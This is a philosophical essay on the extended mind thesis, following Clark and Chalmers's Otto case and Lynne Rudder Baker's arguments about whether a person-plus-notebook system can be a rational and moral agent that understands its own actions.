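# Whether an extended cognitive system can be a rational and moral agent and understand its own actions

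## Extended minds and the questions they raise about agency

The extended mind thesis is the claim that a person's mental states, such as beliefs, can consist partly of things outside the body. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers set out the thesis and its best-known example in *The Extended Mind* (1998), and philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued about it ever since. Most of the argument is about where thinking happens, and less of it is about who does the thinking and who acts on it. When someone works out a sum on paper or finds an address in a phone, the person and the object carry out a cognitive task together and make up an extended cognitive system. Whether such a system could also be an agent, with reasons for its actions and some understanding of them, is a separate question, though the 1998 paper moves from extended systems to agency within a page.

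### Otto, Inga and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button to turn it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including 200 to select the button. They also had evidence that players press it to find out whether a shape will fit, and so use it to think. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that does the button's work. They thought it clear that the implant's work would be part of the player's thinking, and saw no good reason to treat the button differently, since the computation is the same and only its location, inside or outside the skull, differs. In *Memento's Revenge*,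 Clark later conceded that the implant is harder to classify. He added the case of a Martian whose species naturally has such machinery, and expected that nobody would hesitate to count its use as part of the Martian's thinking.

The parity principle comes from these cases. If a part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside a head, then it is part of the thinking for as long as it does that job. Clark calls this a rule of thumb. Critics have often read it as a demand that the outer process resemble the inner one, and then pointed to differences between them. For instance, human memory shows recency effects (people recall the last items of a list better than the middle ones), and a notebook does not. Wilson and Clark reply in *How to Situate Cognition* that this reading gets the test backwards. If Martians had a memory without recency effects, we would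 still call it memory. They compare the principle to a veil of ignorance, behind which we judge a process without knowing whether it happens in a brain or on paper.

Clark and Chalmers give a further argument that beliefs can extend beyond the head, using two imagined museum-goers. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, finds "53rd Street" in the notebook and walks there. Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, because most of what anyone believes lies unused in memory at any moment. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook. On their view, a state counts as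 a belief because of its role in guiding what a person does, and the notebook entry has that role for Otto. They add a twin of Otto, identical to him from the skin inward, who once wrote "51st Street" by mistake and so walks there instead. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although nothing in their heads differs.

Plainly not everything that a person could look up is something the person believes. Clark and Chalmers picked out four features of Otto's case that make the word "belief" fit:

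1. Constant use: where the notebook bears on a decision, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Easy access: he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. Automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there as a matter of course.
4. Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers called the last criterion, past endorsement, arguable because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering. Clark left it out of his later list. The omission matters more for agency than for belief. Without this criterion, a stranger who altered the notebook overnight might give Otto a belief he had no part in forming. Clark and Chalmers raise that case but leave it open.

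The remaining conditions are still strict. Clark judges that a book on a shelf at home fails them, and so does a search engine on a phone, because people do not automatically trust its results, though that habit could change. Another person can meet them in rare cases. Clark and Chalmers cite the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife's much better memory for them. Wilson and Clark doubt that any notebook people actually carry would pass, so Otto is a test case and a poor guide to how ordinary people relate to their diaries.

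### Four claims about Otto

People who discuss Otto tend to conflate four claims, each stronger than the last. One can accept any of the first three without accepting the next.

The most modest view is that thinking depends on tools. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, calls this embedded cognition and prefers it to any stronger view. On this view, Otto depends on his notebook, and a psychologist who ignored it would misunderstand him, but his thinking consists of what his brain does when he reads the entry and decides where to go. Rupert compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion. He argues that if embedded cognition explains the findings of psychology as well as extended cognition does, we should keep to it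 because it preserves more of what we already think.

Extended cognition is the claim that tools do part of the thinking. On this view, looking up the address is part of Otto's remembering, and the notebook is part of that process along with his brain. Someone can accept this and still deny that Otto had any belief about the street before he looked. Clark and Chalmers acknowledged that their Tetris argument doesn't rule out that the brain alone determines a person's beliefs and desires. A critic can therefore say that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about 53rd Street after he looked. Clark reports that this is the most common response to the story. He answers that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory held the address and then consulting it, but we don't, because the extra step explains nothing. This answer works only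 if Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, which Clark and Chalmers stipulate.

Lynne Rudder Baker, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, also accepts a version of extended cognition, but she denies that the person extends too. Her reason rests on the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels. What a whole person believes, intends and does belongs to the personal level. The mechanisms that make this possible, which scientists explain in computational, neurophysiological or physical terms, belong to subpersonal levels. Baker's test for a personal-level state, in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis* (2009), is whether the person can come to acknowledge it as her own. An unconscious desire that someone recognizes after years of therapy passes, but the neural activity underlying it does not. Otto's wish to see the exhibition is therefore at the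 personal level, while the nerve signals by which he reads his own handwriting are subpersonal. Baker allows that the notebook can be among the physical carriers of Otto's cognitive processing, and that he and it form a cognitive system, but she denies that it is part of a larger Otto. The notebook is hard to place in this scheme, since Otto also picks it up and reads it, as a whole person handling an object. Baker finds the same problem in Clark's treatment of tools, which covers both the gardener's spade and the neural implant.

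The extended mind thesis proper puts part of Otto's belief in the notebook, but it leaves open who the believer is. Baker notes that Robert Wilson held in 2004 that mental states can extend into the world while their subject remains the individual organism. William James wrote in 1890, in a passage Heersmink quotes in *Varieties of the extended self*, that the line between what a man calls "me" and what he calls "mine" is hard to draw. On Wilson's view, the line falls between Otto, who has the belief, and the notebook, which holds part of it.

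On their last page, Clark and Chalmers extend their claim from the mind to the agent. They write that "Otto himself is best regarded as an extended system" and that it is better to "see agents themselves as spread into the world." They argue that a person's standing beliefs are part of who that person is, and some of Otto's are in the notebook, so the notebook is part of who Otto is. They say that anyone who rejects this conclusion will have to leave standing beliefs out of the self and reduce it to whatever is passing through consciousness at the moment.

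Baker calls this a false dichotomy, and her logic seems right, whether or not one accepts her wider view of persons. A person can have standing beliefs without being composed of whatever carries them. The comparison with Inga was about what it takes to believe something, so it does not justify inferring that what is part of Otto's belief is also part of Otto. Rupert observes that Clark, too, sometimes resists the extended view of the self, partly out of concern about agency and moral responsibility.

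The step looks easier than it is because "self" has several meanings. Heersmink, who lists philosophers on both sides of the step, distinguishes three: the momentary subject of experience, the person who can reason and reflect, and the self made up of a remembered life story. A notebook full of memories might well be part of Otto's life story without being part of the agent that walks to 53rd Street. In the sense that matters for rationality and responsibility, an extended agent is one whose parts include items outside the body, so that the whole system, and not only the man in it, does the walking.

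### The coupling objection

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject every claim here stronger than embedded cognition, at least for human beings as they now are. Their paper *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. The answer, on Clark's theory, is that it was coupled to the mathematician. Coupling is a close causal connection, and Adams and Aizawa point out that it does not make one thing part of another. The neurons that set off a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. They call the mistake of supposing otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. In their view, whether a process is cognitive depends on what kind of process it is, so one needs a "mark of the cognitive". They propose that cognition must involve content that does not derive from social convention, as the meaning of written words does. The usual reply is that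 coupling alone is not enough, but the right kind of coupling is. Wilson and Clark imagine a hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, that sits in the skull but exchanges no information with the rest of the brain. It would not be part of its owner's working cognitive system, whereas a hippocampus in a distant vat, fully integrated with the rest of the brain, would be. They add that a whole can have a property that its parts lack. A leader leads by standing in certain relations to other people, who need not be leaders, and in the same way a system that includes the notebook can think even if the notebook does not.

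The reply meets the charge of a simple fallacy, I think most readers would agree, but it leaves a good deal unsettled about Otto.

In a blog post, *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010), Aizawa responds to Clark's suggestion that coupling shows ownership by arguing that owning a thing does not settle whether it is a mere tool or part of cognitive processing. The same point applies to agency. Otto may fully own his notebook, and some of his thinking may even take place in it, without the notebook being part of the agent.

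### Three questions for an extended system

Suppose all the same that Otto and his notebook do form a single candidate for agency. What would it have to be capable of?

A rational agent forms aims and beliefs, acts on them for reasons, and can correct them when they conflict. This ability to correct them distinguishes it from a device that merely responds to its surroundings. If one page of Otto's notebook puts the museum on 51st Street and another puts it on 53rd, a rational agent that comes across both entries will see that they cannot both be right and try to find out which is wrong. One can then fairly ask whether the extended system has corrected its beliefs or whether Otto has corrected them.

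A moral agent can weigh moral reasons and act on them, and others can fairly hold it responsible for what it does. Suppose Otto has promised to meet a friend at the museum, but he has carelessly copied down the wrong address and leaves the friend waiting. The question is whether the agent who owes the friend an apology could include the notebook. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. That would bear on how others can wrong Otto, not on who does wrong when Otto acts. More recently, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues address responsibility directly in *AI-Extended Moral Agency*. They consider people who use AI-extenders, devices that do part of their users' thinking without being independent agents, and ask whether these devices enlarge or diminish their users' moral agency.

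People who know what they are doing, in the sense relevant here, know what they are intentionally doing as they do it, without having to observe themselves and draw conclusions. Philosophers call this practical knowledge. If someone stops Otto on the street, he can say at once that he is going to the museum, while a detective would have to follow him to find out. But Otto knows from his notebook that his route leads to 53rd Street.

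Baker put these three demands to extended systems as questions in her article *Technology and the Future of Persons*. Can an extended system be a rational agent? Can it be a moral agent? Can it understand what it is doing while it is doing it? The third question is given here as a summary of the article, *Re Technology and the Future of Persons*, reports it. In the article, Baker uses "person" to mean a rational and moral agent that understands itself, so a system that failed to meet any of the three demands would not be a person. *A Possibly-Uncharitable Response To Lynn Rudder Baker on Extended Cognition* (2013), by one of her critics, brings out why the questions are a challenge for extended systems, which do not keep the same parts. Otto has his notebook in the morning, perhaps a borrowed map in the afternoon, and neither in the shower, and defenders of the extended agent hold that one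 person lasts through all these changes. Baker thought that no such person could, and answered no to all three questions. Clark, drawing on Daniel Dennett, thinks that a person is a shifting coalition of parts even without a notebook.

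## Baker's argument that an extended system is not an agent

Baker denies that extended systems are agents, but she accepts in her 2009 paper that what people think depends partly on the world around them, a view called content externalism. Her example is Pam, who lives on Earth and thinks that water is wet. Pam has a molecule-for-molecule duplicate on another world, where the liquid people drink and swim in looks like water but has a different chemical composition. Baker argues that the duplicate cannot have thoughts about water, although her brain is in the same type of state as Pam's. Baker also accepts that the vehicle of a thought, the physical thing that carries it, can lie partly outside the skin. She denies that either fact makes the thinker any bigger. Her 2009 paper presents her case against extended agents mainly as a claim about what persons are, and her 2013 article *Technology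 and the Future of Persons* presents it as a claim about what extended systems can do.

### Two qualms about extended persons

Baker's first qualm is that Otto does not become larger when he uses his notebook. She says that Otto is a single concrete thing and that "Otto and his notebook" does not name another. She compares the system they form to a brainstorming session. Tom, Dick and Harry may form a cognitive system while they trade ideas, but she argues that this gives us no reason to count the group as an individual in the sense in which each of them is one. This comparison is no argument against Clark and Chalmers. Calling the group an agent would add a fourth agent to the three people, whereas Clark and Chalmers claim that the one agent present, Otto, is larger than we thought.

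In the same passage Baker objects to what she takes to be Dennett's view, on which there is thinking but no thinker and tool use but no tool user, only temporary couplings of parts. She replies that there is no tool use without a tool user. In *Making sense of ourselves*, Baker (2016) similarly holds that people must already exist before they can tell stories about their own lives. Her point about tool use works against someone who denies that there are users, but not obviously against Clark and Chalmers, who keep the user and count the notebook as part of him. Adding that nothing can be both a tool and a part of its user does not help, since people use their hands.

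Baker also asks what would make a shifting hybrid the same person from one day to the next. She considers, on her opponents' behalf, the answer that Monday's hybrid and Tuesday's are the same person if the same human body is part of both. She does not pursue this idea, and it would be awkward for her opponents to adopt, because who Otto is would then depend on his body alone and not on his notebook. Later in the paper she adds that transitory hybrids do not form a kind of thing about which science could state laws. This objection is weakened by her doubt, expressed in a note, that any science will ever connect particular brain states with particular thoughts.

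Baker's second qualm is that Clark's broad use of the word "tool" blurs the personal and subpersonal levels. She says that she mentions the two qualms without arguing for them, since she has defended her view of persons elsewhere. How convincing they are therefore depends on that view.

### The constitution view

Baker calls her account of persons the constitution view. Constitution is the relation between a thing and what makes it up, and she distinguishes it from identity. In the right circumstances, something of one kind gives rise to something of a new kind, as when a piece of plastic constitutes a credit card or a sum of DNA molecules constitutes a gene. A human organism likewise comes to constitute a person once it has developed enough to support a first-person perspective. The person and the organism then take up exactly the same space, but they are not identical, because they have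 different persistence conditions. The organism continues to exist as long as it keeps up certain biological functions, while the person continues to exist as long as she has a first-person perspective.

Baker distinguishes persons from human organisms for two reasons. She wants to say that human organisms belong to the animal kingdom like any others, but that persons are something new in the world. She also wants to allow that one person can have different bodies at different times. Someone who received an artificial heart, then a cochlear implant, then bionic replacements for more and more of her neural tissue might end up with a wholly inorganic body. She would still be the same person, provided that her first-person perspective had continued throughout.

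This perspective is the ability to think of oneself as oneself. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, tells a story to show that this ability requires more than information about someone who happens to be oneself. Kidnappers seize J. Johnson, a New York millionaire, hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont. He loses his memory, scrapes a living on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery and reads that J. Johnson's financial empire has collapsed, so he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. However much he reads about J. Johnson, he still has to recognize that he himself is J. Johnson.

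Baker later divided the first-person perspective into a rudimentary and a robust stage. Infants and many animals have the rudimentary one. *Machine Intentions* (Berkich 2018) quotes an example from Baker's 2013 book *Naturalism and the First-Person Perspective* of a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. The dog reasons from its own position without any concept of itself. The robust stage requires that concept. Baker argues in *Human Persons as Social Entities* that it also requires a language, and therefore a community of speakers. On this view infants, unlike dogs, count as persons because they belong to a kind that typically develops the robust perspective.

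In *Beyond the Cartesian Self*, Baker rejects the idea that a self is one part of a human being. On her account, "I" refers to the whole embodied person, and thinking about that person in a special way does not create another object to think about. So when Otto thinks "I am going to the museum", the thinker is Otto, not his brain, and Otto is exactly as large as the body that constitutes him.

Baker asks what holds a hybrid together over time, but she also has to explain what makes today's first-person perspective the same one as yesterday's. Weber, in *Baker's First-Person Perspectives*, notes that she takes each perspective to persist through time and to be incapable of division or duplication, and finds that these features fit badly with her arguments that we have such perspectives at all. Reichlin, in *First-Person Morality and the Role of Conscience*, also thinks that she has trouble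 saying what counts as the same perspective over time, and attributes this to how little importance she gives the body. Baker's complaint that hybrids lack clear identity over time is weaker if persons, as she describes them, lack it too. But Reichlin's objection does little to support the case for extended agents, because if living in a particular body matters more to being a person than Baker allows, there is even less reason to count a notebook as part of one.

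### What counts as part of a body

In place of the extended mind, Baker offers what she calls a modest proposal. It has two clauses:

1. Whatever physically carries a person's mental states is causally integrated with the rest of her subpersonal parts.
2. In some people, part of what carries those states is not biological.

Baker regards the second clause as established fact. Cochlear implants already restore hearing to profoundly deaf people, and babies who receive one as early as six months can learn to hear and speak almost normally. She also cites Clark's example of a Californian spiny lobster in which an artificial neuron worked successfully with fourteen natural ones. She expects the boundary between organisms and machines to get fainter, but this does not worry her because a device that becomes part of someone's body helps to constitute that person, so the person still ends where the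 body ends.

Baker allows that a body can contain devices, and she gives a rule of thumb for which devices count as part of it. A bionic device must (a) be causally integrated with whatever else keeps the body functioning, and (b) be permanently in place, either under the skin or attached to the outside of it. Anything the person connects only occasionally, or can take off at night, fails the second condition.

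A cochlear implant meets both conditions because it works together with the parts of the body that process sound and stays where the surgeon put it. Someone who hears her name through an implant and turns round is therefore an agent with an electronic part. But most users also wear a microphone and a sound processor on the outside of the head, which they take off to sleep. Condition (b) has the odd result that only the implanted part of the device belongs to the user's body, although neither part works without the other.

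Otto's notebook meets neither condition, even if he always carries it. His body functions without it, so it fails condition (a), and it is not attached to him, so it fails condition (b). If he strapped it to his arm permanently, it would meet only condition (b).

A computer that a person controls by thought is harder to classify. Baker describes quadriplegic patients who think "Move left" and see a cursor move left on a screen. Electrodes detect the accompanying brain activity, and radio signals transmit it to the computer. By Baker's rule, an implant that stays in the brain is part of the patient's body, but the computer across the room is not. She allows that the computer may still be part of the vehicle of the patient's cognitive activity, as the notebook may be of Otto's. She applies the same rule to functions other than thinking, so an artificial heart is part of the patient but the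 ventilator a patient breathes with is not. Buller (2013) concedes that links between brains and machines suggest that a person can extend beyond the body, but defends the importance of the boundary at the skin and skull.

It is not entirely clear how the notebook fits Baker's first clause. If vehicles are integrated with a person's *other* subpersonal parts, they should themselves be parts of the person, yet she says that the notebook can belong to a vehicle without belonging to Otto's body. She may mean that the notebook carries some of the subpersonal processing behind Otto's belief, but not the belief itself. That would fit her remark that the proposal is a modest version of extended cognition.

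Condition (b) raises a more serious difficulty, because the idea of a first-person perspective does not require it. Baker allows that a person can survive the replacement of everything that constitutes her, so an extended system cannot fail to be a person merely because its parts change. She could reply that only rapid change is a problem, but the speed of a change seems a poor reason to deny that someone exists. Her better answer is that the parts must form an integrated body at every moment, and in the 2009 paper she does describe persons as "constituted by integrated systems". But integration comes in degrees. A defender of the extended Otto could accept it as the standard and still ask why an item that Otto consults all day and trusts without a thought must also be permanently attached.

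### Rational agents, moral agents and machines

Baker's 1981 argument that machines cannot act shows most clearly what she thinks an agent needs. She reasoned that agents must be able to form intentions, that forming an intention means endorsing a thought such as "I shall do A", that only something with a first-person perspective can have such a thought, and that machines lack this perspective. A computer can print the word "I", she argued, but the word is just another name for the machine, and a computer might systematically use it when answering for a different machine. A woman who complains of heartburn cannot be wrong about whose ailment it is, even if she is wrong about what it is. Baker also denied that a program could produce the perspective by applying rules to information. Oedipus knew that Laius had died at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at one, but still did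 not conclude that he was the killer. Berkich replies that a caveman who scrambles up a tree to escape a sabre-toothed tiger has no time to think "I shall climb this tree", yet surely acts intentionally. Berkich prefers Donald Davidson's account of intention, which requires only that suitable beliefs and attitudes cause the action in the right way. He adds that machines learn from sensors and by trial and error, so they are not limited to what a programmer told them. The teaching notes *Baker's Argument* make the same point about learning, but grant that it leaves open whether any series of simple steps could produce a first-person perspective. Baker later counted infants and dogs as minimal agents, but kept the stricter requirement for rational and moral agents.

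The argument does not carry over directly to Otto and his notebook, since that system has a person in it. Baker even lets a thing borrow a perspective from the person it constitutes: a human organism has one derivatively, because it constitutes someone who has one in her own right. A defender might hope that the extended system could borrow Otto's. Baker rules this out by denying that Otto and the notebook, or Otto's body and the notebook, constitute anything at all. Her general argument combines the 2009 paper with a passage from her 2013 book that Reichlin quotes, where she writes that "nothing can be a moral agent without a robust first-person perspective". It runs roughly as follows:

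1. Only something with a robust first-person perspective can be a rational or moral agent.
2. Only persons can have a robust first-person perspective.
3. A person takes up the same space as her body and does not extend beyond it.
4. So no system that includes things beyond a person's body is a rational or moral agent.

The conclusion follows because, if Otto and his notebook together were a rational agent, they would have a robust perspective and so be a person larger than Otto's body, which the third step excludes. But Clark and Chalmers deny the third step. They could accept the first two and say that the extended Otto is the person who has the perspective. Baker therefore needs a non-circular reason to hold that a person does not extend beyond the body.

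Baker's 2013 article seems to offer an argument that an extended system is not an agent. According to *A Possibly-Uncharitable Response To Lynn Rudder Baker on Extended Cognition*, Baker agrees that someone acts rationally when Otto reads the address in his notebook and walks to the museum. But she argues that only the human being does so, because he would still find ways to learn the route without the notebook. The critic thinks this reasoning needs an unstated premise that if something is part of a rational system, the system cannot perform its rational actions without it. People who have had lobotomies are a counterexample. They can still walk, speak and do many things for reasons, so the lost tissue was not necessary for those actions, and by the premise it was never part of the rational system. Anyone who accepts this seems to be left with two rational systems in one body before the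 operation, one that includes the tissue and one that does not. The critic is sympathetic to the idea of overlapping persons, but Baker clearly is not. The critic admits that Baker may not hold the premise, but finds no other way to reconstruct her argument.

Baker could answer that she does not need the premise. Before the operation, the brain tissue was a living part of the body, integrated with the rest and permanently in place, so it was part of what constituted the patient whether or not any particular action depended on it. The notebook was never part of Otto's body. This answer is consistent and handles the lobotomy case. But the claim about Otto finding his way then no longer supports the argument, which depends entirely on the test for what belongs to a body, and that test was what needed support.

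Something can also be necessary for an agent's actions without being part of the agent. Baker holds that nobody could have a robust first-person perspective without a language, or a language without other speakers. A linguistic community is therefore necessary for every rational action that Otto performs, yet she does not count it as part of him. If being necessary is neither required nor enough for being a part, we learn nothing about whether the notebook is part of Otto by asking whether he could manage without it.

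It isn't obvious that Otto could make the trip without his notebook, because he has Alzheimer's disease. He might ask a passer-by for directions, but he would have to remember the answer during the walk or write it on his hand. Most of the ways he could still get there would use some other outside aid. The claim is plausible if it means that he does not need this notebook for this trip, but much less plausible if it means that he could run his life as he does now with no such aids at all.

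Baker might instead mean that the aim and the intention are Otto's, since he is the one who can think "I shall go". This reading would make her argument stronger. Without the notebook, Otto would still want to see the exhibition and would look for another way to get there, while the notebook without him is only a book with an address in it. This shows that the notebook isn't an agent, which nobody had claimed, but something can be part of an agent without having aims on its own. The tissue that surgeons remove in a lobotomy has no aims on its own, yet it was part of someone who had them.

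Baker also denies that an extended system is a moral agent, for much the same reason, according to the critic. Suppose again that Otto copies down the wrong address and leaves his friend waiting. If he had lost the notebook on the way, he would still have made the promise, and his friend would still have a complaint against him. If this is an argument about necessity, the critic's earlier objection applies, because Otto would owe his friend just as much if he had lost a finger.

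Baker's first-person requirement gives her a stronger argument when the reasons for acting are moral. As Reichlin explains it, moral reasons concern the relationship between oneself and other people, so nobody can act on them without some image of himself as himself. If Otto's illness has made him forget a promise, his notebook may be the only place where he can find out that he made it. When he reads "Otto promised to meet a friend at noon," he is like J. Johnson reading the newspaper, because he learns something about a person who is in fact himself. He still has to recognize the promise as his own before he can treat it as an obligation, and the notebook cannot do this for him. A defender of the extended mind would reply that Otto has used the notebook for so long that he no longer notices any such step, which is how Clark and Chalmers describe him. This reply is less convincing for promises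 than for addresses, because an address can guide Otto whoever wrote it down, while a promise binds him only if he made it.

In the abstract of *Tätigsein und die Erste-Person-Perspektive* ("Agency and the first-person perspective"), Baker holds that all moral agents are persons but not all persons are moral agents. The exceptions are presumably infants. In the 2013 article, Baker defines a person more strictly, as a rational and moral agent that understands itself. If some persons are not moral agents, showing that an extended system is not a moral agent would not show that it is not a person, so Baker would still need the claim that persons do not extend beyond their bodies.

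Her third question was whether an extended system can understand what it is doing while doing it. She again answered no, arguing that a grab bag of tools cannot understand itself.

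## Clark and Dennett's argument that a person is already a coalition of parts

Clark would accept much of that description but deny that it counts against extended agents, because he thinks a human being without any gadgets is a grab bag too. In a passage that Baker quotes and rejects, he describes the self as a "hastily cobbled together coalition of biological and non-biological elements" whose members change with time and setting. His book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) applies this to tools, which for him include brain circuits as well as pens and phones. *Minds, Machines, and Memory* quotes him as writing that no tool is "ultimately in control, or the 'seat of self'", and that human individuals "just are these shifting coalitions of tools." In *Reinventing Ourselves*, Clark calls the result a soft self, a collection of resources that is always open to change and spans body and artifact.

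If Clark is right that people are coalitions of parts, Baker's first two questions are easy to answer. People are rational and moral agents, so a coalition can be a rational and moral agent. Giving Otto a notebook adds a part to the coalition but doesn't change what kind of thing he is. The argument therefore depends on whether people without notebooks are already coalitions.

Baker and Clark agree on more here than their tone suggests. Neither believes in an inner user who sits in the brain and operates the rest. Baker thinks the agent is the whole embodied person, while Clark thinks it is the whole coalition of parts. They disagree about how large the whole is and whether it can remain one thing as parts are added and removed.

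### Ecological control

In *The Active Body*, Clark (2008) describes what he calls ecological control, in which a system reaches its goals by relying on dependable features of its body or surroundings, without managing every detail of what happens. He offers this as an alternative to picturing an agent as a commander who issues detailed orders, a picture that makes it hard to see how a coalition could do anything on purpose.

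Clark's basic example is walking. Honda's humanoid robot Asimo walked by precisely controlling the angle of each joint, and it used about sixteen times as much energy as a person does to carry the same weight the same distance. Nineteenth-century toys that waddle down a slope with no motor or controller help explain the difference, because they show that legs with the right shape and weight swing forward by themselves, as a pendulum does. A person crossing a room therefore needs to set a direction, let gravity and the swing of the limbs produce most of each step, and add a well-timed push or a little damping where needed. Powered robots that work this way come close to human energy efficiency. Stability can also depend on details that no designer would have thought to control. A running robot called Puppy had aluminium feet that slipped slightly, which helped it find a stable gait. When its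 builders added rubber pads to stop the slipping, it began to fall over.

Clark thinks that much of human reasoning works in the same way. In a passage from *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, quoted in the exchange *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?* (Collins, Clark and Shrager 2008), he lists what goes into mathematical skill: a rough natural sense of quantity, a culture's number words, tables learned by rote, and pen and paper. Suppose someone decides to multiply 47 by 36. Her decision sets the goal. Her memory supplies the product of six and seven, so she writes down the 2 and carries the 4. The paper holds the first partial product, 282, while she works out the second, 1,410, and the columns keep the tens under the tens. She intentionally arrives at the answer, 1,692, without ever having the whole problem in mind at once.

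An experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues, which Clark describes, suggests that people keep little in their heads when they can look things up. Participants copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern before picking up a block and again afterwards, apparently to get the colour the first time and the position the second. When the experimenters changed a block's colour while a participant was looking elsewhere, the participant usually didn't notice. Clark concludes that people recruit, on the spot, whatever mix of resources will give an acceptable result with the least effort, and that whether a resource is inside or outside the head matters only if it affects the effort. He admits that it is far from obvious how to compare the effort of remembering with the effort of moving one's eyes. Rupert could accept the whole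 experiment as a case of embedded cognition.

A more pressing problem is who or what does the recruiting. *Supersizing the Mind*, the 2008 book that opens with this chapter, separates the question of what assembles a cognitive system from where the system does its work once assembled. As *Enculturating the Supersized Mind* points out, Clark gives control of the assembly to the biological brain, which he calls the "essential core element" in human thinking. That seems to bring back the inner user. In *Extending the Predictive Mind*, Clark (2022) suggests that the brain selects actions by predicting what would follow from each. This would explain how a person comes to reach for a pencil without assuming that anyone inside the head understands the options. The brain could then choose the members of the coalition without being the agent, just as a personnel department chooses a firm's staff without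 being the firm. But the brain would still be the one permanent member and would pick all the others, so Baker could reasonably say that the agent goes wherever the brain and body go.

### The shrinking argument

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, raised the same imbalance as an objection in the 2008 exchange. When something goes wrong between him and his computer, he has to repair it, and the computer never repairs him. Clark agreed, but denied that this settles where the agent ends. He borrowed an example from Chalmers, in which a person could lose her visual cortex and still be the same agent, even though the cortex is part of the machinery of her mind while it works. Clark added that he can exist without his index finger and put a plaster on it, but the finger can't exist without him or put a plaster on him. He said the parts of an agent are all like this, "fingers all the way down."

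These examples fill out the argument that Clark and Chalmers made in a few lines in 1998, when they warned that expelling the notebook would shrink the self. In its general form the argument runs as follows:

1. Someone gives a reason for calling Otto's notebook a mere tool. He could lose it and still be Otto, or he has to consult it, or it does no thinking by itself.
2. The same reason applies to things in Otto's head. He could lose a skill or some of his memories and still be Otto, he sometimes has to search his memory for a name, and no single brain circuit thinks by itself.
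3. Anyone who applies the reason consistently must therefore expel memory, skill and one part of the brain after another.
4. In the end only a passing moment of consciousness remains, or nothing at all.
5. Since that is absurd, the reason was never good enough to expel the notebook.

The argument succeeds against the three reasons in its first step, but this does not show that there is no good reason, and Baker is right that it poses a false choice. By her test, Otto's visual cortex belongs to his body and his notebook does not, so she can exclude the notebook and keep everything in his head. *Extended Selves and Beast-Machines* sets a different limit on how far the self shrinks. It roots the self in the body's regulation of itself, which is more basic than consciousness, and counts a device as part of the self only when it becomes anchored in the brain systems for self-regulation and self-control.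 Such a self is larger than a moment of consciousness but need not include everything a person thinks with.

Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, finds two different accounts of Otto in the 1998 passage, one as a coupling of an organism with outside resources and one as a bundle of mental states. A paper notebook cannot be a member of a bundle of mental states, although it might carry one of them. Harris suggests reading Clark and Chalmers as saying that the organism and the notebook together realize or constitute Otto without being identical to him. Clark told Collins something very similar, that different coalitions may realize the same agent at different times. This improves on the claim that people just are coalitions, because it allows the agent to last while the coalition changes. It also brings Clark surprisingly close to Baker, who thinks that different bodies can constitute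 the same person. Harris describes a variant of Baker's view on which a body together with outside items could do so. The main remaining difference between Clark and Baker is then her rule about permanent attachment.

Clark needs a rule for what counts as part of the self, or everything a person handles will count. In *Reinventing Ourselves* he distinguishes incorporating a tool from merely using it. Experimenters recorded from the brains of macaques that were learning to pull in food with a rake. After five minutes, some nerve cells that had responded to objects near the hand responded to objects along the whole length of the rake. This happened only when the animals used the rake, not when they just held it. A creature that instead worked out its reach from the rake's length would only be using the rake, not incorporating it. Clark concedes that it is harder to know what to look for in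 the case of thinking. He suggests that a person has incorporated a source of information when she solves problems in a way that simply takes for granted that the information will be there.

That seems too broad. A walker takes for granted that the floor will be there, but nobody counts the floor as part of the walker.

### Dennett's centre of narrative gravity

Dennett tries to explain why a coalition with no one in charge should seem, to itself and to others, to be a single lasting person. His 1992 essay *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* compares the self to a centre of gravity in physics. A chair's centre of gravity is an abstract object that we use to work out, for instance, when the chair will tip over. It is not one of the chair's atoms, and it may lie in the empty air under the seat. Dennett thinks the self is also an abstract object, the point around which people's stories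 about themselves cohere. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to look for the self in the brain, and he mocks the idea that a scientist might one day point to a cell in the middle of the hippocampus and announce that it is the self.

In the same essay Dennett imagines a machine that writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert." Gilbert is a character, and nothing inside the machine is Gilbert. Dennett then imagines putting the machine into a robot and having the story follow what happens to the robot, so that when someone locks the robot in a closet, Gilbert calls for help. He thinks that a human brain likewise contains no self but produces a story about one.

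A useful fiction cannot literally be a rational agent. A centre of gravity cannot push anything, and a character in a story cannot weigh evidence. When Otto copies down the wrong address and leaves his friend waiting, the friend has a complaint against someone who could have checked the address, which an abstract point could not have done. But Dennett does not have to say that the fiction acts. The robot takes in information and moves about, and it describes what it does as the actions of Gilbert. On Dennett's separate account of agency, something counts as having beliefs and aims if we can reliably predict its behaviour by supposing that it has them. By that standard the whole system could be the agent, with or without a notebook, while the self is only the system's way of describing itself.

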